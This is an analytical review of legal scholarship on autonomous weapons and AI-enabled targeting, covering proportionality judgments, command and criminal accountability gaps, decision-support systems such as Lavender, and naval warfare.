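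Trabucco and Heller make a fuller case, citing an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and assumed that the people were men because they wore no headscarves, but they were using the scarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. A machine does not get tired or frightened. Experiments have also found that carrying a gun makes people more likely to see guns in other people's hands, which would not happen with a machine.

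This is good evidence that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but weaker evidence that machines would make fewer. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. The share is so high partly because Iraq destroyed only eight, and telling friend from enemy is a different task from telling civilian from soldier. For machines, they cite a security system that identifies, with nearly 95 percent accuracy, the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway. Identifying weapons in a field in Afghanistan is much harder. A system trained mostly on combat data can also acquire something like the soldiers' expectation of an enemy.

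Trabucco and Heller accept that machine judgment lagged behind human judgment, particularly in recognising when a civilian has joined the fighting. They propose letting weapons attack only targets whose status is beyond question. They rightly treat the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons as a research programme. Bo (2025), a researcher in international law, rejects comparing the two, or their errors.

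Even a good comparison of machines with soldiers would not settle whether an attack was lawful. The legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would do, which may be better than what exhausted soldiers actually do. If soldiers misidentify one target in five and a machine misidentifies one in ten, the machine is more accurate, but using it in a crowded street could still be unreasonable.

### Does the law require a human decision?

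For Schmitt and Thurnher, people still make the legal judgment, but at an earlier stage. Jensen (2020) goes further in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, an article in the Center's journal. He argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but do not require a human to perform it, so the law should allow a weapon to do the analysis if it can do so at least as well as a human. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, who said there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

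The treaty places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to mean that people must make judgments suited to the context. Jensen reads the phrase as covering everyone from the person who fires to senior commanders, so people remain responsible even if a machine selects the target. He borrows the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a target through cloud. The pilot has not seen the target or checked the intelligence, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on colleagues who approved the strike.

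Ekelhof's example shows that the person who releases a bomb need not make every legal judgment, but in that case someone had examined the particular target. When an autonomous weapon finds a tank by itself, people have approved only a type of target and an area. The dispute is over whether that approval is enough, so the example of the pilot cannot settle it.

Jensen also argues, in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), that the law does not currently require a human decision, because states have not agreed that it does. This lack of agreement is a good reason to deny that a new customary rule has emerged, but it is a weaker answer to the Red Cross, which says that the existing rules already require human judgment. Disagreement among states about what a treaty means does not make the more permissive reading correct.

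Jensen also quotes a practical objection from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, that a system learning to recognise proportionate attacks would need examples with precise labels. Such labels can hardly exist, because the law leaves "excessive" vague on purpose. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this problem because a person picks the ceiling, but a weapon that did the whole analysis itself, as Jensen imagines, would have to solve it. To check compliance, a court would need to know what the machine had forecast and whether that forecast was well founded, since counting casualties would not be enough.

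Both positions look different now that AI has improved. Schmitt and Thurnher said that people would keep making the subjective decisions "absent revolutionary change in artificial intelligence capabilities". General-purpose AI systems can now read a set of reports, reason about a target's value and revise their answer when the facts change, so it is no longer safe to assume that software cannot assess military advantage in context. AI is already used on the battlefield, and Sari (2026) includes target engagement among its possible uses in Ukraine.

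It remains uncertain how reliable such assessments would be in combat, with poor data and an enemy trying to deceive the system. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that AI systems are hard to test with traditional methods. The difficulty of testing is a better objection than the claim that no machine could ever weigh proportionality, because it applies even to a very capable system.

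Better AI does not weaken the argument that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, because that argument requires only a simple machine with cautious limits. But better AI does undermine Schmitt and Thurnher's assurance that people will keep making the legal judgments, since they based it largely on what machines could not do. If a weapon can set its own limits and give plausible reasons for them, an armed force may see little need for a person to set them. On Jensen's reading, the law would allow the force to leave that decision to the weapon.

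## What has the Center published on AI in targeting since, and whom does it hold responsible?

Human Rights Watch also objected in 2012 that if a fully autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully, there would be no fair and effective way to hold anyone legally responsible. Two papers by the Center's lawyers have rejected this objection, one by Schmitt and Thurnher in 2013 and one by Kraska, now the Center's chair, in 2021. Since then the Center's journal has mostly published outside authors on the subject, and several of them think the objection is at least partly right.

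### Commanders, programmers and designers

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that even when a weapon acts independently in an engagement, someone programmed it and someone decided to launch it. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. So is an operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed, because that is an indiscriminate attack. A superior who ordered the attack is also guilty. One who did not order it may still be liable under command responsibility if they knew or should have known of the crime and did not prevent or punish it. Schmitt and Thurnher call the idea of prosecuting designers "spurious", unless someone designed the system specifically to commit a war crime.

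Because everyone in these examples has done something wrong, the examples show only that existing law can hold people accountable for misusing an autonomous weapon. They do not support the article's broader conclusion that humans "will always be accountable" for its use.

In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), Kraska argues that there is no accountability gap because a commander is always directly and individually accountable for every weapon and tactic the force uses, including AI. By accountability he means more than criminal guilt. Commanders answer to military and civilian superiors and face political, institutional and legal sanctions, including those under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American code of military law. For example, a Navy captain can lose command if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, even if nobody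 committed a crime.

Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, considers this kind of answer too simple. The Center published his book, *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025), but he is not on its staff. In a blog post, *Bill Boothby on his new book “AI Warfare and the Law”*, he complains that conference speakers too often answer questions about responsibility by saying that the commander is always responsible. Other people make decisions long before a weapon reaches a commander, so Boothby sets out legal duties for software designers, manufacturers, procurers, testers, legal reviewers and defence ministry officials, as well as for commanders and operators.

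These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" can mean several things. Military accountability runs up the chain of command, and a superior can remove an officer who has committed no crime. Criminal liability requires proof that a particular person committed or contributed to a crime with a guilty state of mind. State responsibility obliges a government to make amends when its forces break the law, even if no individual is guilty. Kraska writes mainly about the chain of command, and Schmitt and Thurnher mainly about war crimes. Boothby asks what each person was required to do before anyone fired the weapon, which could matter to a military inquiry, a trial or a claim against the state.

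Scholars disagree about designers' liability. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, argues that a developer could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime even if far from the battlefield. Several international tribunals have required only that the helper knew the help would assist a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's narrow exception. An engineer's guilt might therefore depend on which court hears the case.

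Coco teaches at the University of Essex, and his article is in Volume 107 of International Law Studies. The volume grew out of a workshop that the College and the University of Reading held at Reading in March 2025. It also covers self-defence, biometrics and the use of AI to prosecute international crimes, and most of its contributors work at European universities and institutes.

### An error nobody foresaw

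Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy rocket launchers in farmland. The weapon has passed its legal review and its tests, and the commander has checked the area for civilians. That evening, dust and low sun make a lorry carrying irrigation pipes look like a launcher to the system. Nobody had thought to test that combination. The weapon attacks the lorry and kills six farm workers.

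Probably nobody has committed a war crime. As Coco explains, the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody here meant to hit civilians or knew that it would happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but a reckless person foresees a risk and accepts it. Every commander knows that weapons sometimes fail, and if that general knowledge were enough, firing any missile would be reckless. Carelessly failing to foresee a particular danger is negligence, which generally does not make someone guilty of a war crime.

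Command responsibility does not apply either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon is neither a person nor capable of intent. In *War torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof concludes that nobody can or should be criminally liable without a wilful human act.

In Kraska's view, the commander must still answer for the strike. Superiors can order an inquiry and relieve the commander, but on these facts they may reasonably decide that the commander did nothing wrong. So there is always someone to question about a strike, even when no one is to blame. An internal inquiry also gives the workers' families no right to compensation.

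The families might have a better claim against the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility and examines the state's responsibility separately. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), thinks it is hard to attribute an unpredictable machine's actions to a state. Attribution seems the smaller difficulty here, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and an officer launched this weapon. Showing that the strike broke the law is harder. The rules on attack allow for reasonable mistakes, so the state may owe the families nothing. Even with a good claim, as Mako notes, they may face state immunity and classified evidence.

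Under Boothby's approach, an inquiry would instead ask why nobody tested the weapon in dust and low sun. If a tester or reviewer skipped a check required by law or official procedure, the inquiry can identify that failure even though it was not a crime. This could prevent another such strike, though it would do little for the families.

If the weapon hits a second lorry a week later, the commander's liability depends on what happened in between. If investigators traced the first strike to the dust and the commander launched again in the same conditions, a court that accepts recklessness could convict. If nobody investigated, the commander could truthfully say that the cause was unknown. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines this problem in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), also in Volume 107. He models how a user's state of mind changes after news of an incident,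 depending on whether the user makes inquiries. He finds a perverse incentive, because people who neglect their duty to monitor a weapon and study its results may be safer from prosecution than those who do it properly.

This defence must have some limit. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that a system has mistaken civilians for combatants, dismisses the warnings and uses it in a city, where it destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty under a recklessness standard. A commander who ignores one report may be able to plead ignorance, but after ten similar reports a court could infer that the commander had accepted the risk. Kwik's argument is strongest after only a few incidents, because AI can fail in such unintuitive ways that one failure may reveal little about the next.

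Several scholars want to change the law or its interpretation:

- Coco suggests that states consider requiring a less guilty state of mind. A negligence standard would weaken the incentive Kwik describes, because a commander could be guilty of failing to find out.
- Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would shift the burden of proof to superiors when forces use AI decision-support systems. This would also make ignorance less useful, but the International Criminal Court's statute protects defendants against a reversed burden of proof.
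- Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders, and even developers and procurement officers, could then be liable as the systems' superiors. Coco's objection applies here too, since command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime and a machine cannot commit one.

### Is the gap new?

Kevin Jon Heller, Trabucco's co-author, argued in 2023 that unforeseen errors are no special reason to reject autonomous weapons. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless he suspected it might fail. Nor is a soldier who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it. Heller therefore thinks the accountability gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers. He expects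 machines to misidentify fewer targets, so there would be fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (May 2025), Bo agrees that the accountability gap already exists but denies that states have to accept it. Many so-called mistakes come from the way armed forces organise their work. An analyst may feel pressured to produce a low casualty estimate, the commander relies on it, and afterwards each can blame the other. AI adds programmers, data labellers and testers to the people who can shift blame. Bo also warns against blaming whoever was closest to the event. As aircraft became more automated, investigators and courts often continued to focus on the pilot, even though the pilot controlled less of the flight.

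Heller is right that a fair comparison has to include the crimes and accidents for which no soldier is held responsible today. But his conclusion depends on machines making fewer mistakes than soldiers, and there is little evidence that they do. Counting mistakes also ignores that a software fault can recur in every copy of a weapon until someone finds it, while a soldier's misjudgement usually affects one attack. Bo reports that no court had yet heard a war crimes case about AI-enabled targeting, so nobody knows how judges would divide the blame.

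### From legal rules to technical requirements

Boothby's 15-chapter, 540-page book fills a volume of the journal. He works out what an AI system would need to be able to do to comply with each rule on weapons and targeting.

The duty to call off an attack is a useful illustration of the method. To comply by itself, a weapon would have to:

1. keep observing the target after launch;
2. recognise a relevant change, such as children getting out of a vehicle;
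3. revise its estimate of the harm and compare it with the limit someone has set;
4. break off or divert in the time left before impact.

Engineers can test each of these abilities separately. If the weapon lacks one, a person may be able to supply it, for instance by watching a video feed, ready to press an abort switch. If nobody can, the commander should use the weapon only where such a change is very unlikely.

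Boothby's list of abilities is more practical than the general question of whether AI can "comply with the law," and it gives designers something to work on before a legal review. But it does not specify how well a system must perform. For the second ability, for example, it does not specify whether detecting the children nine times in ten is enough. Boothby does not claim the list is complete, and he has invited corrections and additions.

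Van Coller (2025) reviews the book favourably in *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby*, calling its recommendations well reasoned and practical. He also notes that it is written mainly from a NATO perspective and may be difficult for readers who do not know the law. The NATO perspective affects the method, because a state that reads a rule more strictly would need a longer list of capabilities. Boothby thinks new treaty law is unlikely soon, so he concentrates on what existing law requires.

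### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack. It falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the earlier debate left it out. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also in Volume 107, that leaving it out was a mistake. Dorsey teaches at Utrecht University and Bo works at the Asser Institute.

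American and NATO forces plan strikes through the joint targeting cycle. Staff turn the commander's aims into a list of possible targets, check the targets, match weapons to them and submit them for a decision. After the strike, they assess the results. Dorsey and Bo examine Israel's reported use of AI in this kind of work since October 2023. They conclude that the software helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that it can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

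The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Bo cites a source who told +972 Magazine that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Mako puts the error rate at 10 percent. If that is right, someone who approved 100 recommendations without a proper check would authorise about ten attacks on the wrong people. These figures come from press reports, and the Israeli military has said that its analysts must verify targets independently.

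Scharf and Bazzy say one reason for such deference is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when people have little time and cannot see how the system reached its conclusion. More training may help, but an analyst would still lack the time to check hundreds of targets.

Schmitt and Thurnher concluded in 2013 that humans are "never really" out of the loop, because people choose where to send an autonomous weapon and what limits to give it. A person using a decision-support system is more plainly in the loop because they approve each target, yet they may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends a morning setting an autonomous weapon's limits. People are still involved, as Schmitt and Thurnher claimed, but their involvement does not show that they make the subjective decisions the law requires, which Schmitt and Thurnher needed to establish.

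Decision-support software may nevertheless make it easier to hold someone criminally liable. Nobody knew of the danger in the farmland case, but an officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, and still approves each one in seconds, has foreseen a serious risk and accepted it. However, superiors may have set that pace. Prosecuting only the officer would repeat the mistake Bo sees in the aviation cases, so a court would also need to examine who demanded so many targets and who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

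The pace of strikes has increased. According to Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command said that it struck more than a thousand targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a decision. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) repeats reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, to support operations linked to Iran. Boothby's division of duties is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer may have built it for millions of ordinary users and may know little about any particular military use.

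### War at sea

Most writers on autonomous weapons have land warfare in mind, often in cities, but the College's field is naval warfare, where the surroundings and some of the rules are different. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, explains that targeting at sea is mainly "platform-based", meaning that forces attack ships and aircraft rather than individuals. An enemy warship is a lawful target as a ship, so a weapon does not have to sort the people aboard into civilians and combatants. It also matters much less whether a civilian has joined the fighting, which is one of the hardest things for a machine to determine on land.

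Targets can also be easier to recognize at sea. A warship has a characteristic shape, engine noise and radar signal, and in mid-ocean there may be no civilians for many miles. An article in the journal's Volume 106 argues that the law at sea may be more accommodating to autonomous weapons because naval warfare differs from land warfare.

Volume 107 includes *AI and Naval Operations* by Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor who has held a visiting chair at the College. He separates attacks on ships and aircraft from naval attacks on land targets. A missile strike on a port is subject to the same rules whether the missile is fired from a destroyer or a lorry, because Additional Protocol I covers attacks from the sea against land. Lawyers still disagree about how far the Protocol's rules on attack apply to fighting that does not affect civilians ashore. Heintschel von Heinegg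 wants navies to train both their AI models and the people who use them, and to involve operators at every stage of development.

The case for treating the sea as easier is good for the open ocean but weaker near coasts and shipping lanes. In *Waging warfare at sea*, Zeith (2026), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, questions whether the maritime domain is still exceptional, given the growing danger to civilian seafarers, infrastructure and supply chains. A merchant ship can become a lawful target by carrying enemy troops, for example, but a sensor that recognises hulls would not detect them. The Vincennes was in the confined waters of the Persian Gulf when it shot down the airliner.

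*From technology to law* reports that Ukrainian Magura sea drones have shot down a Russian helicopter and a Russian fighter jet, and asks whether such a drone is a warship or only a means of warfare. The answer affects who is responsible for it. Under the law of the sea, a warship needs an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. If the drone is a weapon, the people who launch it are responsible for it, much as they would be for a torpedo. If it is a warship, a navy has to identify its commander, who may be ashore and in charge of dozens of other drones.
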